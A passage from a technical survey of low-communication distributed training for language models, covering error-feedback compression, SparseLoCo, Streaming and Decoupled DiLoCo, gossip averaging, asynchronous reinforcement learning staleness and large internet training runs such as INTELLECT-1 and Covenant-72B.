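where $f_0$ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, $L$ is the smoothness constant, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared length of the noisy gradients. If the learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the first two terms shrink as $1/\sqrt T$ and the last as $1/T$. Only the last term contains $\delta$, so in the long run compression costs nothing. The long run starts after roughly $1/\delta^2$ steps, up to constants. That is 10,000 steps if top-k keeps 1 percent of the entries, but a million if it keeps 0.1 percent, which is longer than many training runs.

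The proof tracks the weights minus the memory, $\theta_t-e_t$, which changes by $-\gamma g_t$ at each step, just as the weights do in plain SGD. The memory stays small, and on a smooth loss a small displacement hardly changes the gradient. The theorem therefore needs a smooth loss. It also assumes a limit on the size of gradients everywhere and a single worker. For convex losses that are not smooth, Karimireddy and colleagues could prove convergence only at a rate that compression slows, however long training runs.

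They also trained an image classifier that reached 75.4 percent accuracy with uncompressed SGD and momentum at a batch size of 128. Scaled sign compression lowered accuracy by 2.2 points without error feedback and by 0.9 with it. At a batch size of 8, where gradients are much noisier, the drops were 36.4 points without error feedback and 0.6 with it.

The limit on gradient size is a strong assumption. Even a quadratic loss violates it, because its gradient grows without bound away from the minimum. Richtárik, Sokolov and Fatkhullin (2021), in *EF21*, removed this assumption by changing what the workers compress. Each worker $i$ maintains a running estimate $\hat g_i$ of its own gradient, which the receiver also holds, and sends only a compressed correction:

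$$\hat g_i^{\,t+1}=\hat g_i^{\,t}+C\big(\nabla f_i(\theta_{t+1})-\hat g_i^{\,t}\big)$$

If the gradient stays at (1, 0.3) and we use top-1 compression, the first message sets the estimate to (1, 0). The second adds the missing 0.3, and the estimate is exact from then on.

This helps when workers have different data. At the joint minimum, their gradients add up to zero but are not zero individually, so compressing them always causes some error, but the corrections shrink as training converges. Richtárik and colleagues proved that the expected squared gradient falls as $1/T$ for any number of workers with differing data. The best earlier bound was $1/T^{2/3}$ and required bounded gradients. Their main theorems assume, however, that each worker computes its gradient over all its data. In language-model training, every batch gives a different gradient, so the corrections do not shrink to zero.

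Error feedback was in use well before there was theory to support it. Richtárik and colleagues trace the method to a 2014 paper that proposed it as a heuristic, and they date the first proofs to 2018.

### Compression on real networks

A compressor with good guarantees can still make a run slower. One problem is that all-reduce relies on a partial sum taking no more space than a single message. Two top-k messages usually keep different positions, so their sum can have up to 2k non-zero entries. The sum of two signs can be −2, 0 or 2, which does not fit in one bit. Workers then have to use an all-gather, in which each worker receives all the others' messages and adds them up locally.

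In a ring of $N$ workers, each worker sends $N-1$ messages during an all-gather, but slightly less than two gradients' worth of data during an all-reduce of full gradients. Compressing gradients by a factor of $c$ and exchanging them by all-gather therefore reduces traffic only if $c$ is greater than $N/2$. With 96 GPUs and sign compression by a factor of 32, each GPU sends about 3 gradients' worth of data, compared with about 2 without compression.

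Low-rank compression can avoid this problem. In PowerSGD, a widely used version, all workers multiply their gradient matrices by the same thin matrix. Adding these products gives the same result as multiplying the summed gradients by that matrix, so workers can combine them with an all-reduce.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems*, timed these methods on up to 96 GPUs with links of about 10 Gbit/s. For one image model on 96 GPUs, a step took 262 milliseconds without compression, 470 with PowerSGD and 1,042 with sign compression. Compression made training faster in only six of more than 200 set-ups. In one of these, BERT, a language model with a larger gradient, ran 18.8 percent faster on 96 GPUs with rank-4 PowerSGD.

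PowerSGD was slower on the image model, even though it is compatible with all-reduce, because compression takes time. On a smaller image model whose backward pass takes 122 milliseconds, PowerSGD took 45 milliseconds to compress and decompress the gradient by a factor of 72, and top-k took 103 milliseconds for a factor of 100. Compression uses the same processor as the backward pass, so running the two together slowed both. An uncompressed all-reduce mainly uses the network, so it can overlap with the backward pass with little slowdown.

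Agarwal and colleagues estimated that PowerSGD helps this kind of model only below about 8 Gbit/s, and that a compression factor of 4 would be enough at 10 Gbit/s. They measured only the time per step, so accounting for any loss of accuracy would make compression look worse.

The hardware and models in that study are now old, but the problems remain. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) lists computing overhead and poor fit with all-reduce as reasons compression often gives no net benefit. To improve the fit, researchers have designed compressors that work with all-reduce, as in *An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2025), and all-reduces with built-in compression, as in *DynamiQ* (2026).

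*EDGC* (2025) reports that its method cuts communication time in language-model training by up to 46 percent, but total training time by at most 16 percent. The method adjusts the amount of compression during the run, because strong compression can harm early training and weak compression wastes bandwidth later.

Compression can also increase the number of training steps needed. In *Error Feedback for Muon and Friends* (2025), compressed runs took more steps than uncompressed runs to reach the same test loss, but their workers sent up to seven times less data in total. On a fast network, the extra steps could easily take more time than the smaller messages save.

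### Compressing outer gradients: SparseLoCo

Local steps reduce the overhead of compression, because a worker compresses once per round instead of once per step. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of SparseLoCo, their method for compressing DiLoCo's outer gradients, at only 0.03 percent of the computation in a round.

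Adding top-k directly to DiLoCo raised the loss sharply when the workers sent only a small share of the entries, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that are sent, until they dominate the updates.

They found the solution by testing compressors with error feedback on DiLoCo without outer momentum. Rounding to 2 bits made no difference, and random-k made the model slightly worse. Top-k produced a considerably better model than training without compression, a result they had not seen in earlier research on compression. They guessed that the error-feedback memory was replacing the missing momentum.

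SparseLoCo builds on this guess by dropping the outer momentum and letting the memory fade slowly. After $H$ steps with AdamW, worker $k$ has an outer gradient $\Delta_k$ and computes

$$p_k=\beta e_k+\Delta_k,\qquad m_k=Q(\text{top-k}(p_k)),\qquad e_k\leftarrow p_k-m_k$$

$Q$ rounds the selected entries to 2 bits, and $\beta$ is usually 0.95. The shared weights move by the average message times an outer learning rate. Without the subtraction in the last formula, $e_k$ would be the running sum that ordinary momentum keeps. Sending an entry resets it, so an entry that a worker rarely sends builds up much as it would under momentum.

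Sarfi and colleagues tested this explanation in two steps. They first gave each worker its own momentum instead of a shared one. This is mathematically equivalent because the average of the running sums equals the running sum of the averages, and the loss was 2.759, compared with 2.760 for DiLoCo. They then removed the largest 25 percent of entries from each worker's momentum after every round, as top-k with error feedback would, and the loss was 2.761. Removing the outer momentum gave a loss of 2.868.

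The main comparison used eight workers to train a model with 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens. It included DeMo, an earlier method that compresses at every step.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Size of one message | Number of exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 steps | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 2.83 |
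| SparseLoCo, 15 steps | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 steps | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data-parallel training while sending 3.12 percent of the entries. Its messages totaled 2.8 gigabytes per worker over the run, about 890 times less than for data-parallel training and 30 times less than for DiLoCo. Positions make up most of each message. An entry's position takes about 6.6 bits and its value takes 2, even though SparseLoCo selects entries within small blocks of 4,096 to keep positions short.

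The saving on a real network depends on how the messages travel. In a ring all-gather with eight workers, each one passes on seven messages, or 120 megabytes, compared with about 900 for DiLoCo's all-reduce. This cuts the saving from a factor of 30 to 7, and with 32 workers it would be less than 2. Workers on the internet can instead upload their messages to a shared storage service, so each sends its 17 megabytes only once. *Covenant-72B* (2026) has since used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet.

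SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo was smaller in a larger model, with 2 billion weights. With 16 workers and an exchange every 50 steps, the losses were 2.36 for SparseLoCo, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data-parallel training. The 0.01 difference between SparseLoCo and DiLoCo could be due to chance, but SparseLoCo sent only 6.25 percent of the entries.

### Choosing how much to send

With most compressors, sending more entries costs bandwidth and improves the model. SparseLoCo is different, as this table of losses for the 512-million-weight model shows:

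| Share of entries sent | 15 steps, 8 workers | 50 steps, 8 workers | 50 steps, 32 workers | 100 steps, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 3.12% | **2.70** | 2.83 | 2.92 | 2.96 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | **2.88** | 2.94 |
| 12.5% | 2.76 | **2.78** | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| 25% | 2.77 | **2.78** | 3.02 | **2.82** |
| DiLoCo (100%) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.87 |

Sending too little delays important changes, while sending too much empties the memory at every exchange, so it no longer replaces momentum. The best share to send rises with the interval between exchanges, perhaps because more steps on more data substantially change more of the weights. It can be lower with 32 workers than with eight. The best share at 15 steps was 3.12 percent, but using it at 100 steps would give a loss of 2.96, which is worse than DiLoCo's.

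Rounding has a similarly abrupt limit. The loss was 2.70 with 2, 3 or 32 bits per value, but 4.79 with 1 bit. This jump can't be predicted from the contraction condition, because the 1-bit version, which replaces each value with the average of one of two groups, still satisfies it. Karimireddy and colleagues had also trained good image classifiers with one bit per entry.

Existing theorems would not have led anyone to SparseLoCo either. They guarantee that a compressed run eventually catches up with an uncompressed one, but give no reason to expect it to do better. Even this guarantee applies only after about $1/\delta^2$ exchanges, which is about 1,000 when workers send 3.12 percent of the entries, and the run had 163. Sarfi and colleagues point out that a 2019 paper had already analysed local steps together with compression and error feedback, but for simpler inner optimizers and without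 outer momentum. Researchers saw the benefit of the memory only when they trained language models with and without it.

Other combinations need their own experiments. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues) splits the momentum into slowly and quickly varying components and synchronizes only the quickly varying ones, which takes up to 16 times less communication than DiLoCo. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of compression to SparseLoCo, for the data that passes between pipeline stages. This raised the loss of a 512-million-weight model from 2.73 to 2.84, and choosing new learning rates for the combination lowered it to 2.82.

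### What an engineer could work out alone

Much of this step needs no experience with neural networks. The rule that compression must exceed $N/2$ in an all-gather follows from counting messages, and simple timing can show that a compressor takes more time than it saves. Error feedback is ordinary numerical practice. A restricted system that knows how to sum numbers accurately could reinvent it, and could also prove that separate momentum on each worker is equivalent to shared momentum.

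The mistake would probably be sending too much. Someone who thinks of compression as a way to save bandwidth would reasonably send as much as the link can carry. With 15 steps between exchanges and room for a quarter of the entries, that gives a loss of 2.77, while sending an eighth as much gives a lower loss of 2.70.

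## Not waiting for every worker: asynchronous training

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo let workers train alone for many steps, but every worker has to finish its round before any can start the next. One slow or broken worker therefore holds up all the others, however little data they exchange. Asynchronous training removes this wait, but some contributions then arrive late or not at all.

### How a late gradient overshoots

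The staleness of a contribution is the number of updates the shared model has received since the worker read the copy it used to compute that contribution. Suppose four workers train a model with a single weight $x$ and a loss of $x^2/2$, so the gradient equals $x$ and the best weight is 0. The learning rate is 0.5. Each worker in turn sends a gradient to the shared model, reads the new weight and starts again.

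All four begin at a weight of 1 and compute a gradient of 1. The first gradient to arrive moves the weight to 0.5, and the next moves it to 0, which is perfect. But two more gradients of 1 are still on their way, and they push the weight to −1. From then on every gradient has a staleness of three, and the swings get wider:

| Updates received | Fresh gradients, rate 0.5 | Stale gradients, rate 0.5 | Stale gradients, rate 0.1 |
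|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.02 | −1.25 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

For a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$ and a constant staleness $s$, training converges only if

$$\gamma\lambda<2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2s+1)}$$

With a curvature of 1, the largest stable learning rate is 2 for fresh gradients, 1 for a staleness of one, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten. At high staleness, this limit is roughly inversely proportional to the staleness. Lowering the learning rate therefore prevents the overshooting, but the model then needs more updates, which can use up the time saved by not waiting.

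Staleness does no harm when the learning rate is low enough. At a rate of 0.1, fresh gradients would bring the weight to 0.28 after 12 updates, while stale ones bring it to 0.14. The stale gradients were computed when the weight was larger, so they produce larger updates, much as momentum does.

### From shared memory to parameter servers

An early version of asynchronous training used processors that share one copy of the weights in a single machine's memory. Ordinary programs lock the memory while one processor writes to it. Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011), in *HOGWILD!*, removed the lock and let processors overwrite each other's work. They proved that SGD still converges at a nearly optimal rate if most gradients change only a small part of the weights, and their program ran about ten times as fast as versions with locks. The proof does not cover language models, because their gradients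 change most of the weights at every step.

In 2012, Jeffrey Dean and colleagues at Google applied asynchronous SGD to large neural networks spread over many machines. They used a parameter server, which stores the shared weights. *Scaling Deep Learning on GPU and Knights Landing clusters* (2017) describes how each worker sends its gradient to the server, which updates the weights and returns a new copy. Later researchers adjusted the learning rate according to how stale each gradient was.

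By the time of large language models, most developers had returned to synchronous training. Douillard and colleagues suspect that data-parallel training became dominant through a "hardware lottery", meaning that it suited the available machines and software. Thousands of researchers have since tuned it, so any alternative would need a lot of work to match it.

### Training while the data travels

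DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst at the end of each round. Streaming DiLoCo, by Douillard and colleagues, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. With two fragments, for example, workers can exchange one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, and the total amount of data sent stays the same. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the largest burst is an eighth the size of DiLoCo's.

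Workers also keep training while a fragment is being synchronized. A worker sends its outer gradient for the fragment, takes $\tau$ more steps, and then receives the average of all workers' outer gradients. It uses this average to apply the outer optimizer to the old shared fragment, then blends the result with its own current version, for example in equal parts. The average is slightly stale because it leaves out the workers' updates from those $\tau$ steps.

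In tests on a model with 500 million weights, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. In a simulation of a much larger model, delays longer than five steps made training little faster, so Douillard and colleagues recommend a limit of five. The loss also barely changed when one of two workers received its updates after one step and the other after as many as five. Workers with somewhat different speeds could therefore train together.

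In a longer test, models with a billion weights reached a loss of 2.45 after 250 billion tokens with both data-parallel training and the full Streaming DiLoCo method, which also rounds outer gradients to 4 bits. The data-parallel workers exchanged 4,418 terabytes, compared with 11 terabytes for the Streaming DiLoCo workers. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo needed only 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep its workers computing 95 percent of the time.

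Fragments also save memory on the chip. DiLoCo has to store the shared weights and the outer momentum, which raises the memory needed for weights and optimizer state by two thirds. With Streaming DiLoCo, a machine can keep both in its ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time onto the chip. For a model with 100 billion weights, this raises the chip memory needed by about 2 percent.

A similar method, FedPart, trains only the layers that workers will exchange next and freezes the others, so that the workers' copies of the frozen layers can't drift apart. Douillard and colleagues tried this freezing with an 18-layer model and got a much worse result, with the loss rising from 2.67 to 3.21.

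Streaming DiLoCo lets a worker be a few steps late, but a broken worker still stops the run. Asynchronous training can avoid this by applying each outer gradient when it arrives, as a parameter server would. *HeLoCo* (2026) describes how slow workers then send outer gradients based on older weights than fast workers do. Outer momentum makes this worse by carrying stale gradients into later updates. Earlier methods delay the momentum or try to predict where it will take the model, while *HeLoCo* corrects each outer gradient according to its direction.

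### Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Google published a system designed to keep training through slowdowns and failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the problem to the CAP theorem about databases, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. If the network between a database's machines breaks, the database must either give up availability by refusing some requests or give up consistency by risking outdated answers.

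In training, consistency means that all chips work from the same weights, availability means that training continues when chips fail, and partition tolerance means that it continues when the network is slow or broken. Data-parallel training keeps consistency and gives up the other two, while Decoupled DiLoCo gives up consistency to get them. The analogy can't show how much inconsistency is acceptable. A bank cannot have two balances for one account, but DiLoCo's workers already hold different weights between exchanges, and only training runs can show how much more the weights can differ without harming the model.

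Each worker, which the Google team calls a learner, trains at its own pace and never waits for the others. A central program, the synchronizer, stores the shared weights and the outer momentum. It runs on ordinary processors, which the team chose for their stability. The model has 24 fragments and each has an interval of 24 steps, so one fragment is due at every step. The synchronizer then does the following:

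1. It waits until a minimum number of workers, the quorum, have reported their progress.
2. It waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, in case others report.
3. It collects the fragment from every worker that has reported and merges their changes.
4. It applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all workers, which overwrite their own versions with it.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be idle. Suppose a training step takes one second and the new fragment should arrive within two seconds. If the quorum takes 0.3 seconds to report and the exchange takes 0.7, one second is left. The synchronizer can wait for more workers during most of that second without delaying anyone. In most experiments the quorum is a single worker, so the grace window largely determines how many workers take part.

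Each worker in this system computes gradients on its own current weights, so the gradients are never stale, but the fragments it receives can be. A worker that returns after a brief absence has outdated weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long absence, it copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy worker while the others keep training.

### Merging unequal contributions

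Fast workers process more text between exchanges than slow ones, so the synchronizer gives each a weight equal to

$$\text{tokens}\times\frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}}$$

Suppose workers A and B take 20 and 10 steps of a million tokens each, and worker C takes 10 steps of two million tokens. Their changes are weighted in the ratio 20:10:40. C counts twice as much as A, although both processed 20 million tokens, on the reasoning that a change is better when it comes from fewer, larger steps. An engineer might reasonably have weighted by tokens alone, which would count A and C equally.

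The synchronizer must also set the length of its step. The team observed that different workers' outer gradients are almost perpendicular. Averaging perpendicular vectors shortens them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71. With $N$ workers, the average is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so 16 workers produce a step a quarter as long as one worker would. This is awkward when the number of participants can change from one exchange to the next, because the step length changes with it.

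The team's solution averages the lengths and the directions separately and then combines them. In the example, the average length is 1 and the average direction is diagonal, so the result is (0.71, 0.71). With 16 workers and a model with 2 billion weights, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. But the outer gradients of the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, often were not perpendicular, and the embedding generally did slightly better with plain averaging.

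The team also tried Iso-C, the merging method that clearly beat averaging in Horoi and colleagues' experiments, but here it did worse than averaging. The team suggests that merging methods suit models that have trained separately for a long time, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo merges part of the model at nearly every step.

Results also differed on how far the outer gradients can be compressed. Rounding them to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. In SparseLoCo, which has error feedback, 2 bits were enough.

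### The failure simulation and the run across regions

A chip that fails once a year on average is fairly reliable, but 1.2 million such chips produce a failure every 26 seconds. The team simulated this situation to estimate goodput, the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps. They compared their system with ordinary data-parallel training and with an elastic version, which pauses after a failure, removes the affected group of chips and continues with the rest. All the goodput figures in this table are simulated:

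| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data-parallel | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 workers | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 workers | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Dividing the chips among more workers helps because a failure interrupts only one worker. Eight workers with 1.2 million chips in total reach the same goodput as one elastic worker with 150,000.

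The assumed failure rate is high. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs works out to one per chip every 3.4 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would have about as many failures as 350,000 chips do in the simulation. The nearest simulated case, with 300,000 chips, gives 80 percent for elastic data-parallel training and 96 percent for eight decoupled workers. This 16-point difference is still large, but much smaller than the one between 58 and 88 percent.

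To measure how the failures affected model quality, the team trained real models on far fewer chips and replayed the simulated failures. Whenever a simulated group of chips dropped out, the real run lost a matching share of its batch. With failures as frequent as on 1.2 million chips, a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision using eight decoupled workers. With elastic data-parallel training, it scored 69.7 and 59.4. When announcing the system, Douillard compared its 88 percent goodput with 27 percent for data-parallel training, but the elastic version's 58 percent is the fairer baseline.

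More workers raise goodput but may eventually harm the model. In tests of models with 2 billion weights at the same failure rate, the text score fell from 55.4 with eight workers to 53.9 with 16. The team expects this drop to be smaller with larger models and longer training.

Douillard reports that the team also trained a model with 12 billion weights on machines physically spread across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The eight workers took about as long per step as they did in a single data centre. This shows that the system can hide communication over long distances, but the published results from the run give its speed but not the model's quality. The announcement's other bandwidth figures, 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 Gbit/s for data-parallel training across eight data centres, are simulated, and the lower one also assumes 4-bit messages.

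The same flexibility lets a training run use chips that are free only part of the time. The team started with four workers and raised the number to 16 for periods that accounted for half the computation. This reduced training time to 62 percent of the original, compared with 80 percent for data-parallel training with the same extra chips. The text scores were nearly equal.

### A perfect goodput and a damaged model

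The most revealing test used chips of different speeds. The team trained a model with 2 billion weights on 26 billion tokens, with four workers on one generation of Google's chips and four on another. The slowest worker was 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10 percent of variation in speed. They compared three rules for when the synchronizer should proceed:

| | Wait for all eight workers | Wait for one | Wait for one, plus grace window |
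|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Average text score | 54.4 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
| Average vision score | 37.6 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every worker left chips idle 16 percent of the time. Waiting for only one worker eliminated the idle time but lowered the vision score by almost a third. The grace window restored nearly all the lost quality without reducing goodput.

The rule that produced the worst model had goodput as high as the rule with the grace window, and higher than waiting for every worker, so the damage would not have been visible from goodput alone. An engineer would also naturally have chosen that rule, since it is the simplest one that never leaves a chip idle.

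Judging by the activity logs, training without a grace window seems to have gone wrong because the synchronizer usually collected one worker's fragment at a time. It therefore updated the shared model far more often, with hardly any averaging. A single worker's change is noisier than an average over eight, and every other worker then overwrote its own fragment with the result.

The drop in the vision score is much too large to be chance. The team tested three ways to divide the same model into fragments, and the results give a rough idea of normal variation. Vision scores in those runs ranged from 35.5 to 37.6, and text scores from 54.4 to 55.4. The difference between 37.6 and 37.0 is therefore negligible, but 25.7 is far below that range. Individual benchmarks could still be misleading, since the damaged model scored higher than the one trained with full waiting (59.8 versus 55.8) on BoolQ,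 a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

The benchmark scores for waiting for all eight workers are all identical to those of an ordinary run elsewhere in the same paper, so the team may have reused that run. This would matter little, because chip speed does not affect which changes enter the average when training waits for every worker.

### Gossip instead of a synchronizer

Workers can also do without a synchronizer by averaging with only a few others at a time, a method called gossip. Suppose four workers hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose average is 4. If 1 is averaged with 5, and 3 with 7, the workers hold 3, 5, 3 and 5. If each worker holding 3 then averages with one holding 5, all four reach 4. When all the workers pair up at random, one round removes on average two thirds of the squared disagreement among four workers, and somewhat more than half among eight. A failed link can abort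 an all-reduce, but in gossip it only reduces the amount of averaging in that round.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) overlaps communication with training without making any contribution stale. At the end of a round, each worker applies the outer optimizer to its own change and immediately starts training from the result. The workers average these starting points in the background. When the next round ends, each worker applies its new change to that average instead of its own starting point. The change is up to date but noisier, because it was computed from a starting point slightly different from the average. For more stability, workers can also average their latest changes in pairs at the end of the round, but they have to wait for this exchange.

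They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on eight GPUs, with 100 steps per round. The last column is simulated for links of 200 megabits per second, a typical speed for a home connection:

| Method | Perplexity, 10 billion tokens | Perplexity, 30 billion tokens | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 17.53 | 14.85 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 18.65 | 15.52 | 53% |
| Pairs only | 19.37 | 15.83 | 66% |
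| Background average only | 19.42 | 15.91 | 100% |
| Background average and pairs | 18.80 | 15.60 | 66% |

None of the gossip methods learned as much per token as DiLoCo, but they could process tokens faster. Koneputugodage and colleagues estimate that training on a trillion tokens at this bandwidth would take 16 weeks with the background average and 29 weeks with DiLoCo. This advantage depends on the bandwidth. At half the bandwidth, the background average takes longer than the computation it runs alongside, and the combined method spends no more time computing than DiLoCo does.

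Koneputugodage and colleagues also derived a bound on how far apart the workers' weights can get. It correctly predicted which methods would have the largest distances, but these distances did not predict the quality of training. With averaging in pairs only, the workers' weights were at most 235 units from their average, compared with 145 with the background average, yet the perplexities were almost the same. A measure of how much the workers' predictions differed tracked the quality of training much better. It also showed which layers caused most of the disagreement. These layers held 43 percent of the weights, and averaging only them in pairs gave a perplexity of 19.15 after 10 billion tokens and raised the share of time spent computing to 82 percent.

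Gossip can also accommodate a worker with a slow link. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, such a worker takes fewer local steps so it finishes its exchange at the same time as the others. A model with 134 million weights reached a given loss sooner this way than with DiLoCo.

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Staleness is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and trains on the results. Writing the answers is the slow part. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that a model with 32 billion weights needs 3.7 hours on one GPU to write 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Many systems therefore run writing and training continuously on separate chips, so the model trains on answers from an older version of itself. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*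 (2026), a strict limit on the age of answers makes one set of chips wait, while a loose limit makes the training data staler. Some staleness may be harmless. In *DORA* (2026), answers one version old were correct 55.6 percent of the time and fresh ones 58.9 percent, but the difference vanished among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems get longer answers, which take longer to finish and so are more likely to be stale. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that doubling the number of training steps between deliveries of new weights to the writing chips roughly halved the largest stable learning rate, much as in the calculation for delayed gradients. With new weights sent every 32 steps, a model with 3 billion weights collapsed after 320 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000001 but remained stable for about 1,400 at 0.00000008. Unstable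 runs could improve at first, so a short test might not have revealed the problem.

### Which parts came from systems engineering

Much of Decoupled DiLoCo comes from ordinary distributed computing. Its workers attach a record of every worker's progress to each message, using a method from 1989, and save consistent checkpoints with an algorithm from 1985. The rule for dividing the model into fragments of similar size comes from a 1969 scheduling result. An engineer could design all of this, and the failure simulation, without knowing what the workers compute.

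The system restores part of the engineer's usual test by making runs repeatable. Two runs normally give different models because chance delays determine which workers take part in each exchange. The synchronizer records every such event, so the team can replay them and obtain exactly the same weights. The run that waited for only one worker would also pass this test, so the test can't distinguish it from the others.

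Other decisions depended on observing trained models. The team had to measure outer gradients to learn that they were nearly perpendicular, except in the embedding. They were surprised that fragments could ignore layer boundaries without harming the model. A restricted system could derive the stability limit for a delayed gradient on a quadratic loss. But to discover that training needed a grace window, it would have had to train the model with and without one and test the results on images, because the average text score fell by only three points without it.

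## Large runs that used these methods, and how to check their quality

Most of the experiments described so far trained fairly small models to compare methods. A few teams have used the same methods in much larger runs, which show that the systems work in practice. These runs are weaker evidence about how much reducing communication lowers model quality, because teams that can afford one large run can rarely afford a second for comparison.

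The runs used two kinds of network. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey, distinguishes an organization that links its own clusters, as Meta did for Llama 3, from a community that pools its machines over the internet. An organization can buy faster links and replace faulty chips, while a community depends on the machines and connections its members provide.

### Runs over the public internet

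In 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Thirty providers lent machines on three continents, and up to 14 machines trained at once (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Each machine had eight GPUs and served as one worker.

The links carried 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s. Workers used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and rounded their outer gradients from 32 bits to 8, which together reduced the data sent by a factor of 400. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent one to seven minutes on an all-reduce. Workers spread across continents spent 83 percent of their time computing, compared with 96 percent when all were in the United States. The GPUs reached 36 to 41 percent of their theoretical speed, close to the 38 to 43 percent that *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* gives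 for Llama 3.

Much of the work was network engineering. Link speeds changed without warning, so a program kept measuring them and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. But at least one decision depended on watching how the model trained. When a new worker downloaded the current weights while the others kept training, its loss rose slightly in its first steps, so the team decided to pause the whole run whenever a worker joined.

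By March 2026, a group led by the company Covenant AI had trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, the largest such run yet. *Covenant-72B* reports that anyone with at least eight recent GPUs could take part. At least 70 participants did, and about 17 contributed to each round on average. Since nobody vetted them, a program called Gauntlet tested a sample of contributions in each round by applying them to the model and measuring how much the loss fell. A contribution that lowered the loss more on random text than on the participant's assigned text received a negative score, because the participant might have copied someone else's work.

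Workers used SparseLoCo and sent 1.6 percent of the entries every 30 steps. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so workers spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. *Covenant-72B* reports this figure for links limited to 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but 70 seconds seems too short for those limits. Each entry takes 14 bits to send, so a worker's message contains about 16 gigabits. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s would take over two minutes, and downloading the messages of 19 other workers at 500 Mbit/s would take another ten. Workers would then spend only about 62 percent of their time computing. The reported 70 seconds would be roughly right if the limits applied to each of a worker's eight GPUs separately.

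The table compares models trained over the internet with models trained in ordinary clusters. The compute column is based on about six arithmetic operations per weight per training token. The scores come from *Covenant-72B*, and the last column averages its seven multiple-choice tests. One of these, MMLU, has questions on school and university subjects with four answer choices each.

| Model | Network | Weights (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²² operations) | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
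|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 | 1.0 | 6 | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 7 | 2.0 | 8 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 | 1.2 | 29 | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 | 1.1 | 48 | 67.1 | 69.6 |
| K2 | Cluster | 65 | 1.4 | 55 | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 | 2.0 | 84 | 65.6 | 71.3 |

Consilience, which used the DeMo compressor, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on average, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. A large run over the internet can therefore process a trillion tokens and still produce a weak model.

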